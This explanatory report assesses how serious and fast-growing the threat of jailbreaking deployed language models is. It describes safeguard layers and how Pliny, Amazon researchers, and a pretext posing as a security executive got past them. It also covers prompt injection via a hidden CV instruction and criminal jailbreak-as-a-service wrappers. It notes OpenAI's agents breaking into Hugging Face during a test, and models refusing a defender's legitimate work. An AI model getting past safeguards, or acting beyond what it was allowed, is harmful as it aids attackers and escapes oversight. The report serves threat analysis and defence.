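# How serious a cybersecurity threat the jailbreaking of deployed language models is, and how fast it is growing

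## What jailbreaking is and what would show that the threat is growing

Jailbreaking a language model means giving it input that gets it to provide help its provider's safeguards are meant to block. Language models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and respond to text with text, including working computer code. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can use. The provider, the company that runs the model, forbids certain uses, such as writing malware (software that damages or spies on computers), and enforces these rules with training, filters and account monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

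The cybersecurity concern is that a thief or spy could jailbreak a model to get help that an honest expert would refuse to give. Jailbreaks sometimes work, and Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that probably no model will ever be fully immune to them. How much harm they cause is a separate and harder question.

### How providers guard a model

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. Once a model can produce text, the provider trains it further on human judgements of its answers, which makes it more likely to decline some requests. The model only tends to refuse these requests, and an unusual enough one can fall outside what the training covered.

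Providers surround the model with filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or both, and stop the exchange when something looks dangerous. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters to stop many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin". A user who gets just past the filters gets help with routine work, and would have to get further past them for help with dangerous requests.

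Account monitoring works over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that condenses many conversations into summaries to reveal patterns that no single message would show. Warnings and bans follow. OpenAI publishes a set of escalating penalties for developers who build on its models, which currently covers suspicious biology and chemistry requests. It may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, or block an individual user, which it currently cannot reverse. An organisation whose users keep making such requests gets a warning and then loses access, usually after seven days. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes broader refusals for accounts the company rates as higher risk. Banned attackers keep the answers they already have, but they have to start again to get more.

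A jailbreak may defeat one of these layers but not the others. Just after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which does not affect the separate filters. The company added that some of the published outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only public information.

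Amazon researchers got further the same month, with a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. But when Anthropic reran the work on older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding. Still, the episode shows that a safeguard can fail without an attacker gaining much.

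Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by scope. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June 2026, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The layers also matter because attackers can try again. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, an attacker with twenty of them would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real tries are not independent, and twenty of them give the filters and account monitors twenty chances to catch the user. But NIST warns that filters may have failures that correlate with those of the models they watch, so the layers' success rates can't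 simply be multiplied together. Mrinank Sharma, who leads safeguards research at Anthropic, describes the aim as making each jailbreak take enough effort that it "deters a lot of people", as quoted in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM.

### Jailbreaking and its neighbours

Suppose a chatbot's provider has told it not to swear, and a user disguises a request until the chatbot writes a birthday poem full of swearing. This is a harmless jailbreak. People also call several other things jailbreaks, or count them in the same statistics.

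Prompt injection turns a model against its user or operator through instructions hidden in material the model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who never touches the recruiter's AI system but hides text in a CV telling it to approve the CV. This can work because a model receives its operator's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Prompt injection and jailbreaking have sometimes been confused. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that NIST had filed jailbreaking under prompt injection in an earlier edition of its taxonomy. The techniques do overlap, since an injected text can itself carry a jailbreak, but they differ in who attacks whom, and a count of "prompt attacks"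 may mix the two.

An uncensored model needs no jailbreak. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them, sometimes on a laptop, without the maker's supervision. People have altered some of these models so that they no longer refuse, and others hardly refused to begin with. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on questions from 13 forbidden categories, and an early open model called Dolly answered about 86% of them without a jailbreak.

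Stolen access means using a model through someone else's account, key or server. A mild case is a student who polishes an essay on a flatmate's paid account without asking. Refusals, filters and account monitoring all still work, but the provider is monitoring the wrong person and may ban them.

Dual-use requests, which either a defender or an attacker could make, are the hardest to distinguish from jailbreaking. A shopkeeper might paste in the code of the shop's website and ask for security holes, and an attacker could send the same words. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware (malware that locks files for payment), high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign work such as fixing known bugs. Whether a high-risk request is honest or criminal depends on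 who is asking and with what permission, which providers can seldom determine from the text alone. Providers can also wrongly refuse legitimate requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned to an open Chinese model while fighting off a break-in because Anthropic's models refused to help.

An attacker who makes a dual-use request and gets an ordinary answer has not jailbroken the model. A false cover story is a borderline case, and it counts as a jailbreak only if the model would have refused the request without it.

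### Why an AI-enabled attack need not involve a jailbreak

Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (July 2023) described a criminal advising other criminals who write poor English to compose a fraudulent email in their own language, translate it, and have ChatGPT make it sound more formal. The resulting fraud is AI-enabled, but there is no reason to think a safeguard had to fail, because polishing a business email is one of the most ordinary things people ask a chatbot to do.

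Models often answered requests that broke the rules, even without a jailbreak. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak. It answered 68.5% on average with jailbreaks, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The questions ranged well beyond crime, and models most often answered those on subjects like political lobbying.

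Some attacks also happen without a malicious user. In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can carry out many steps by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI now treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers that need separate protections.

To call an attack jailbreak-enabled, an investigator needs evidence that the attacker asked a model for something its safeguards would have blocked, got around them, and used the result. Most of that evidence is in the conversation, which the provider and the attacker hold and the victim almost never sees. A phishing email (a fake message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), for example, looks the same however its author produced it.

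### From attempt to harm

For a jailbreak to hurt someone, five things have to happen in turn. Someone attempts it, the safeguard fails, the output is useful, an attack uses it, and a victim loses something. As rough arithmetic:

expected harm = attempts × share that get through × share of those that are useful × share of those used in an attack × average loss per attack

In a hypothetical case with 10,000 attempts, if a tenth survived each of the next three steps, ten attacks would result. If attempts doubled while the share that got through halved, there would still be ten. So a rise at one step proves little about the total. The formula also uses averages, which hide extremes. One universal jailbreak of a very capable model, used by a skilled group, could do more harm than thousands of minor ones.

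People most often skip the step of checking whether a jailbroken model's answer is useful. Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the subject, and they argued that this ensured the answers could cause harm. That standard seems too generous, since a model can give specific steps that are wrong or that any search engine would have supplied. The better measure is uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks starts from uplift and gives the lowest grade to a jailbreak that provides none, however well it works. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but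 the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The word "nascent", which some security specialists used in 2023, means that little of something exists yet, while "fast-growing" describes its rate of increase. Something can be both, since a rise from five cases to fifty is tenfold growth and still only fifty cases. Both the level and the rate can be checked at each step.

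| Step | What "nascent" would mean | What "fast-growing" would mean | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts a jailbreak | Few people try, mostly out of curiosity | Criminal attempts rise faster than AI use in general | Criminal forums, providers' misuse records |
| The safeguard fails | Bypasses are rare, narrow or short-lived | Newer models give way more often, or for less effort | Tests of safeguards |
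| The output is useful | Other tools do the job about as well | The gap over other tools widens | Experiments on usefulness, comparison with attackers' other options |
| An attack uses it | Investigators know of a handful of cases | Confirmed cases multiply under steady reporting rules | Attackers' logs, reported intrusions, misuse records |
| A victim loses something | Losses are too small to see in the totals | Losses outrun the earlier trend, and investigators can tie the excess to jailbreaks | Breach, fraud and vulnerability statistics |

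Calculating a growth rate takes at least two measurements made in the same way. Global Security Mag's *Check Point Research* (2023) relayed a January 2023 warning from the security company Check Point of "fast-growing interest" in ChatGPT among cybercriminals. The warning, issued when ChatGPT was about six weeks old, was based on three cases from underground forums. Three cases establish that some criminals were trying ChatGPT, but they cannot show a growth rate, and a criminal using ChatGPT has not necessarily jailbroken it. Counts of provider bans go up when a company hires more investigators as well as when abuse increases. Crime statistics come closest to measuring real harm but are the least useful for identifying its cause, since a fraud report records the money lost and seldom how the criminal wrote the message.

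### From hobbyists to criminal forums

The first people to jailbreak chatbots were mostly playing. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* records that users had found several ways round ChatGPT's refusals by the end of the day OpenAI released it, at the end of November 2022. Over the following year Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 did so only once, and the researchers concluded that most of the sharers were amateurs. However, 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. From September 2023 most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts, where anyone could copy one without knowing how it worked. By then criminals had also taken an interest. In July 2023 the email security firm SlashNext reported threads offering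 jailbreaks on cybercrime forums, and that August the maker of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid for it.

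## What experts and official bodies have said since 2023

In September 2023 the email security firm SlashNext published a blog post about online groups that traded jailbreaks for ChatGPT, and called the practice "still in its experimental phase". Trade publications covered the post and included comments from people at other security companies. One called jailbreaking "somewhat nascent" but alarming, and another saw little sign that it mattered. Experts have since repeated both views, though usually about AI in general, and government agencies have added forecasts with dates and probabilities.

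### The exchange of September 2023

Security Boulevard's *Exploring the World of AI Jailbreaks*, a reprint of a SlashNext post, describes chatbots that criminals advertised to each other as custom-built language models. SlashNext's researchers concluded that most of these products, WormGPT excepted, passed the customer's requests to a jailbroken version of a public chatbot. The developer of one of them, EscapeGPT, confirmed this to the researchers. The buyer's only gain was anonymity, since some sellers took cryptocurrency and asked for no login. SlashNext sells email security. The post's example of a jailbreak at work was a chatbot giving advice on a more persuasive phishing email, and the post ended with an offer to demonstrate the company's product.

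Callie Guenther managed threat research at Critical Start, a cybersecurity vendor. In TechNewsWorld's *Digital Desperados ‘Jailbreaking’ AI Systems for Thrills and Profit*, she called jailbreaking "somewhat nascent" but said its potential applications were "vast" because it lets people generate content "with little oversight". She also worried about anonymity. When a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot through a reseller, the provider monitors the reseller's account instead of the criminal's. Guenther was describing what could happen and named no attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends*, she said that jailbreaking communities were driven mainly by exploration, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs.

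Shawn Surber, a senior director at Tanium, which sells software for managing companies' computers, told TechNewsWorld that he saw little evidence of "a significant difference". He accepted that AI helped people write phishing emails in a foreign language and let inexperienced coders assemble malware faster, but he had seen no sign that professional criminals were gaining an advantage. He compared the market for criminal chatbots to Black Friday, with sellers "hyping their product to buyers who aren't doing their own research". He worried far more about attackers taking over the chatbots on legitimate websites, which has more to do with prompt injection than with jailbreaking.

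Guenther and Surber may well both have been right in 2023, because they were addressing different questions. She was describing the early steps toward a loss, in which people tried jailbreaks and some safeguards failed. He doubted that the output gave professionals anything they lacked.

James McQuiggan of KnowBe4, which sells security training for office staff, asked a chatbot how to hack into an organisation, and it refused. He then posed as a security executive commissioning a test of his own company, and it gave him a framework for the test and a list of tools. This was a jailbreak, since the model had turned down the plain request. But an introductory course in security testing covers much the same ground, so it's hard to see what a criminal would have gained.

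The three articles all draw on one blog post and one small set of comments, so counting them separately overstates the number of independent observers. Security Boulevard's *Malicious Actors Exploiting AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Tips* has the same remarks from Guenther and Surber as TechNewsWorld, nearly word for word. It also credits Guenther with a comment about helping to secure language models that Infosecurity Magazine credits to Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells AI-based security.

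### The Ben-Gurion warning of 2025

The language became much stronger in May 2025, when *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "immediate, tangible, and deeply concerning". The researchers, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, which still worked on many leading models. They developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tried, and reported it to several providers. Some never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

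This is decent evidence that providers were slow to repair known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of a cybersecurity threat. Fire and colleagues gave no success rates, did not test whether the answers were correct or more useful than a web search, and cited no attack that had used such answers. They used "tangible" to describe what a model will write when asked. Their examples covered bomb-making, money laundering and insider trading as well as hacking.

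The "dark LLMs" in the paper's title include both ordinary models that have been jailbroken and models built or altered to have no safeguards. These need different remedies. A provider can patch its own chatbot, but nobody can recall an uncensored model from people's laptops, as the researchers pointed out. They mentioned several signs of growth, including cheaper training, the spread of open models and a Reddit forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT with about 141,000 members. The membership figure is a single count and includes curious people as well as criminals.

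Two outside academics commented on the paper, according to iAfrica. Ihsen Alouani of Queen's University Belfast warned that jailbreaks could help people produce convincing scams and disinformation and learn about weapons. He wanted companies to make the models themselves more robust, with independent oversight. Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University urged organisations to treat language models like any other critical software, by testing them continually and working out in advance who might attack them and how. This advice would be sensible whether jailbreaks had caused a lot of harm or very little, and neither man offered evidence of how much they had caused. OpenAI replied that its latest model was more resistant to jailbreaks, and Microsoft sent a link to a blog post.

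### Sceptics and their critics

Sceptics have been just as persistent. After the security company HYAS presented an experimental AI-driven malware program as a sign of undetectable attacks to come, Ruben Boonen of IBM's X-Force security team complained of "so much hype around AI" in Kosinski's *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*. At the Black Hat Europe conference in 2025, Candid Wüest, a researcher at the security company xorlab, argued that media reports greatly overstated what defenders were seeing. xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats* recounts the talk.

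Marcus Hutchins has made the fullest version of this case. He is known for stopping WannaCry, the global ransomware outbreak of 2017, and now works for Expel, a company that helps customers detect intrusions. In a discussion that Expel hosted in April 2026 (transcribed in Finch, 2026, *AI malware*), Hutchins said he did not think AI malware was becoming "a greater threat than regular malware".

He argued that attackers write their malware before they break in, so it makes little difference to the victim whether the work took three months or three hours. He also addressed the popular fear of malware that uses AI to rewrite its own code and evade antivirus software. He pointed out that criminals could already buy self-rewriting malware before AI, and that defenders long ago moved on to watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like.

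Hutchins had also tested the models. When he posed as a beginner, he tended to get malware that did not work. When he posed as someone with moderate skill, he got working code built on common techniques, because a model tends to reproduce what appears most often in its training data. Antivirus software catches the most common malicious techniques most easily. Using his full expertise, he could hand over the tedious parts and finish a little faster. He gave no counts or model names, so this is one very skilled person's experience and not an experiment, though unlike most commentators he knows what working malware looks like.

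Much of Hutchins's irritation was with his own industry. A paper carrying the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had claimed that a very large number of ransomware attacks were AI-powered, and it circulated for months before it was withdrawn. When Hutchins and some other researchers read it, they found, among other things, that its list included WannaCry, which appeared more than five years before ChatGPT. He called the paper fraudulent and said executives had seized on it because they needed its claim to be true in order to sell AI security products.

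Hutchins's argument hardly involves jailbreaking, but one of its premises depends on it. He argued that criminals lack the money, computing power and researchers to build anything like Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic had just restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. He didn't see criminals getting hold of such models "unless we give them to them". Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Since then, criminals have only needed to get round the safeguards on such a model, not build one themselves. Hutchins compared WormGPT to painting a house with a toothbrush, but its poor quality now matters far less to his conclusion than how well those safeguards hold.

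Hutchins's premise that language models would "cap out" before they could replace a human operator also now looks weak. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise yet built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. The exercise had no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", and titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The models were not attacking a live target, and Hutchins's point about timing still holds for malware. It doesn't apply to finding flaws in software, because attackers are trying to find them before others fix them.

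In 2026, Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, the Cisco unit that tracks attackers, advised, "Don't trust model guardrails." Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that he based this view on chat logs that hackers had exposed by mistake. In those logs, models that had refused a request often helped after the user claimed to have permission. Biasini had hoped for more protection, but he also said that models are in "a tough spot" because they have to serve people who hunt for vulnerabilities for a living.

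Biasini advised companies that might come under attack to log what AI agents do on their networks and set traps for hostile ones, instead of relying on a provider to turn attackers away. Cisco sells network security, so it stands to gain from this advice. But Biasini had the most direct evidence about jailbreaking among the experts here, because he had seen what attackers asked and how the models answered. He was also closer to Hutchins than the slogan suggests, since in the Talos logs, too, experienced hackers gained a good deal while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools.

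Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a similar argument about open-weight models in July 2026. It said that attackers cannot simply ask one to run a whole campaign, but that experts who use them find flaws and work through attacks faster. By that summer, then, few informed people still disputed that AI helps skilled attackers. They still disagreed about how much the extra speed harms victims.

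### What official bodies have predicted

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts about AI and cyber attacks since January 2024. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. They express each judgement using a standard British government scale, on which "unlikely" means about 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. Outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence. The published 2025 forecast contains the analysts' conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, although the minister Pat McFadden, when presenting it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

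The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It predicted the largest gains in social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), including a "significant uplift" for novices, from a low base. It was less clear about malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A table listed a moderate uplift for novices and only a minimal one for organised criminals, but the text said that any limited uplift would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. The forecast covered AI misuse in general and did not mention jailbreaking.

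The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, did mention jailbreaking. In one short passage, its analysts judged it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards on available AI models and commercial security-testing tools, so that they could sell AI hacking tools as a service. This would improve the abilities of novices, hackers for hire and political activists from a low base. The idea was more precise than anything either side had offered in 2023. If a few experts do the jailbreaking and everyone else rents the result, the number of people who can jailbreak a model is a poor measure of the danger. SlashNext had described a crude version of that business in its account of EscapeGPT.

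The rest of the 2025 forecast was about AI in general. The analysts considered it "almost certain" that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems that had not been updated. They considered fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027, but warned that "technical surprise is likely".

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. The review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "unlikely" to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Among the headline forecasts, Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that, before the end of the forecast period in 2028, ransomware criminals would hit critical national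 infrastructure with the help of AI-powered malware. It also thought it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the agency's head, went further and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also given a timescale of months, not years. Yet Horne's explanation had little to do with jailbreaks. In his view, AI had made it possible to find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, but it had not created new kinds of attack. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar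 ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service.

Jailbreaking could contribute to the danger Horne described, since a jailbroken model can be used to look for flaws. An uncensored model, a stolen account, or an ordinary answer to a dual-use request could also contribute. His forecast would be just as worrying if every safeguard worked and attackers used open-weight models instead.

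*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment from outside Britain. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full control over the content. They found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed attackers actively use AI. Whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain", because better detection may also explain a rise in recorded attacks.

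The *International AI Safety Report 2026* then assesses each kind of attack separately. It judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), because such work is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources describe attackers using it. This evidence makes a contribution plausible but doesn't show how large it was. The experts judged AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, although some attackers would be unlikely to act without it. They thought AI had also contributed to the development of attack tools, but again probably as a secondary cause. The chapter covers AI misuse in general and discusses safeguards mainly as a dilemma, since a model that refuses too many security requests hinders defenders.

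Europol, the EU's police agency, published its eleventh *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment* on 28 April 2026. Riehle (2026) explains in *IOCTA 2026* that the assessment covers developments in 2025, with chapters on online fraud, cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation and the tools that enable cybercrime. According to the summary in Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, criminals are using AI tools to work faster and on a wider scale. This finding is again about AI use in general and doesn't show how often anyone had to get past a safeguard.

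### How the forecasts have turned out

The deadline for the NCSC's 2024 forecast passed in January 2026. Its 2025 forecast runs "to 2027", which could mean the start or the end of that year, so that deadline is either close or about a year away.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: more attacks, with more impact, within two years | Almost certain | AI in general | Several kinds of attack rose, but AI's share of the rise is uncertain |
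| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | AI in general | Seems right |
| NCSC, 2025: skilled criminals work on getting round safeguards, then sell the result | Highly likely | Jailbreaking | First half borne out by the Talos logs |
| NCSC, 2025: more attacks on systems without updates | Almost certain | AI in general | No matching rise visible in November 2026 |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | AI in general | In serious doubt |
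| NCSC, 2026: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | AI in general | Open |

The 2024 forecast that AI would lead to more attacks is hard to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes one source that found a 32% rise in attacks on people's online identities in the first half of 2025, and another that found an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations over a year. These figures match the forecast's direction but don't show that AI caused the increase, since ransomware gangs can grow for many other reasons. The NCSC had proposed that a rise in the volume and complexity of attacks would itself "indicate" that attackers had put AI to effective use. That test is circular, because any such increase would have confirmed the forecast, whatever its cause.

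The analysts were more accurate about the kind of change to expect. They predicted improvements to old methods, with the clearest gains in deception, and Bengio and colleagues found much the same two years later. The forecast's text on malware and exploits has proved more accurate than its table. Hutchins's tests and the Talos logs suggest that experts gain more from AI than novices.

The 2025 judgement about systems without updates has not come true on schedule. Software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and officials take this as proof that AI has transformed the search for vulnerabilities. But Martin reported in November 2026 that experts had "not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation". Attackers may need time to catch up, or defenders may be fixing the flaws before attackers can use them. The NCSC also predicts that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use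 AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale, across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

The NCSC's forecast that full automation was unlikely has held up less well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from beginning to end. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No criminal was directing them, so this was arguably not the kind of attack the NCSC meant. But the forecast assumed that skilled people would have to stay involved, and that technical claim now looks too cautious. One such event does not discredit the NCSC's probability scale, since "unlikely" still allows about a one-in-three chance. It still means that forecasts from early 2025 about AI's hacking ability are a poor guide to 2027.

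### How far to trust expert opinion

Kranz, in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, argues that companies which sell security products should not be the ones to define the threats, and accuses Trend Micro of talking up AI dangers because it sells AI-based tools. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to sceptical experts as well as alarmed ones. Surber, Boonen, Wüest and Hutchins all worked for companies that sold security products or services, and a company that sells basic security benefits from advice to ignore the hype and get the basics right. Expel's *AI malware*, a companion piece to the Hutchins discussion, is more balanced. It concludes that AI does lower the skill attackers need, but that the effect is "less dramatic than claimed".

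Repetition is a bigger problem, because it makes one observation look like several. At least three articles repeated SlashNext's post, with overlapping quotations. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, likewise restates the Ben-Gurion paper's warning and takes further details from The Guardian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on AI developers' own investigations for much of what it reports about state-backed attackers. When an official body agrees with a provider about misuse, it may therefore be relying on the provider's own report.

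Some forecasts are worded so loosely that they are nearly impossible to get wrong. One example is the NCSC's forecast about "AI-powered malware". If the term includes any malicious code that a model helped to write, ransomware criminals have probably used it already. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a report that one ransomware group deployed a data-destroying script that a language model had likely written. The forecast then requires only that such a group hits a power company or a hospital. If the term means malware that queries a model while it runs, the forecast is much bolder. Bengio and colleagues described such malware as experimental, and easy to disrupt because a provider can close the account it depends on.

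None of the people quoted by name here stated probabilities. Phrases like "somewhat nascent", "immediate" and "not seeing much evidence" are so vague that it would be hard to mark them right or wrong later. The NCSC's scale is a real improvement. But if it works as intended, one or two of every ten "highly likely" judgements should fail, and checking that would take dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes. There are only a handful of documents, and they are full of phrases like "more effective and efficient", which are too vague to check.

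People who investigate break-ins can say with authority that attackers are still using stolen passwords and old flaws, and when many of them see nothing new, that is some evidence that attacks have not changed much. Their experience is much weaker evidence about jailbreaking, because they seldom see the attacker's conversation with the model. A survey of a thousand security managers would have the same problem. Surber's failure to see much evidence in 2023 was therefore a reasonable basis for doubting that AI had changed attacks very much, but it was little help in judging how often criminals were getting past safeguards.

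## What criminal forums and markets show

Investigators rarely see what an attacker asked a model, but they can often see what criminals tell each other about using models. Cybercrime forums are websites where people trade stolen data, malware and advice, and many are open to anyone. Criminals use Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, in much the same way. Researchers study these places by counting keywords, reading posts and buying the products on sale.

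Keyword counts cover the most material but are the hardest to interpret. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum reachable only with anonymity software. The posts dated from February 2018 to January 2026 and mostly concerned fraud and hacking. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contained any of 32 AI-related terms. The names of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT came up 109 times, and a group of terms that included jailbreaking came up 77 times.

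AI mentions per month rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but the most common keyword was "ChatGPT", which nobody could have written before the product existed. A keyword count also treats a post from a satisfied customer the same as a complaint about a scam.

Forum posts show what people want and what frustrates them, though the posters may lie or exaggerate. Researchers have to obtain a product and test it to confirm that it exists and works, which takes money and ethical approval, so the samples are small.

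### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

WormGPT, the chatbot whose maker claimed about 200 paying customers in August 2023, had launched that March, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* by Ciancaglini and Sancho, who track criminals for the security company Trend Micro. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the creator shut it down that August, after intense attention from the press and police.

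Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots still exploiting the WormGPT name, and a website that claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors for a new WormGPT, a figure they doubt. Rapid7 found that the modern versions share no code with the original. Many are wrappers, thin programs that pass the customer's messages to a jailbroken mainstream model. SlashNext had described a similar method in 2023.

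*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models. The researchers collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised such services, 14 in all. The researchers obtained nine of the services and looked for the underlying model by reading source code, watching network traffic or checking the hosting page.

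BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT's traffic contained labels for GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak, which fits what its developer had told SlashNext. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, so they may not have needed a jailbreak. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked.

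Xanthorox is a more recent example. Its seller charges $300 a month and claims to run an uncensored model on private machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined it and found evidence that it hides its use of one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes Xanthorox as relying on jailbroken commercial models. Google is well placed to know because it can inspect the accounts that use its own models.

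Criminals jailbreak commercial models mainly to save money, since other companies have already spent billions on them. They can also download uncensored models, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judge that none of these is as powerful as the adapted version of Google's Gemini that they believe Xanthorox uses. They call the usual business "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which the seller has to find a new jailbreak whenever the provider blocks the old one.

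*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reports that about 30% of the uncensored products that attackers discussed were public models with ready-made jailbreaks. The other 70% were open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. This mix differs from Ciancaglini and Sancho's, possibly because they concentrated on paid services while BI.ZONE also included free ones. If BI.ZONE's proportions are right, better safeguards on commercial models would not affect most of these products.

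### What buyers paid and what they got

In 2023, Lin and colleagues found criminal chatbots priced from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT, with WormGPT at €109 a month. They pointed out that a ready-made computer worm cost $399, twice as much as a month of the most expensive chatbot. But the two prices aren't directly comparable, because the worm is ready to use and the chatbot is a tool that might help someone write one.

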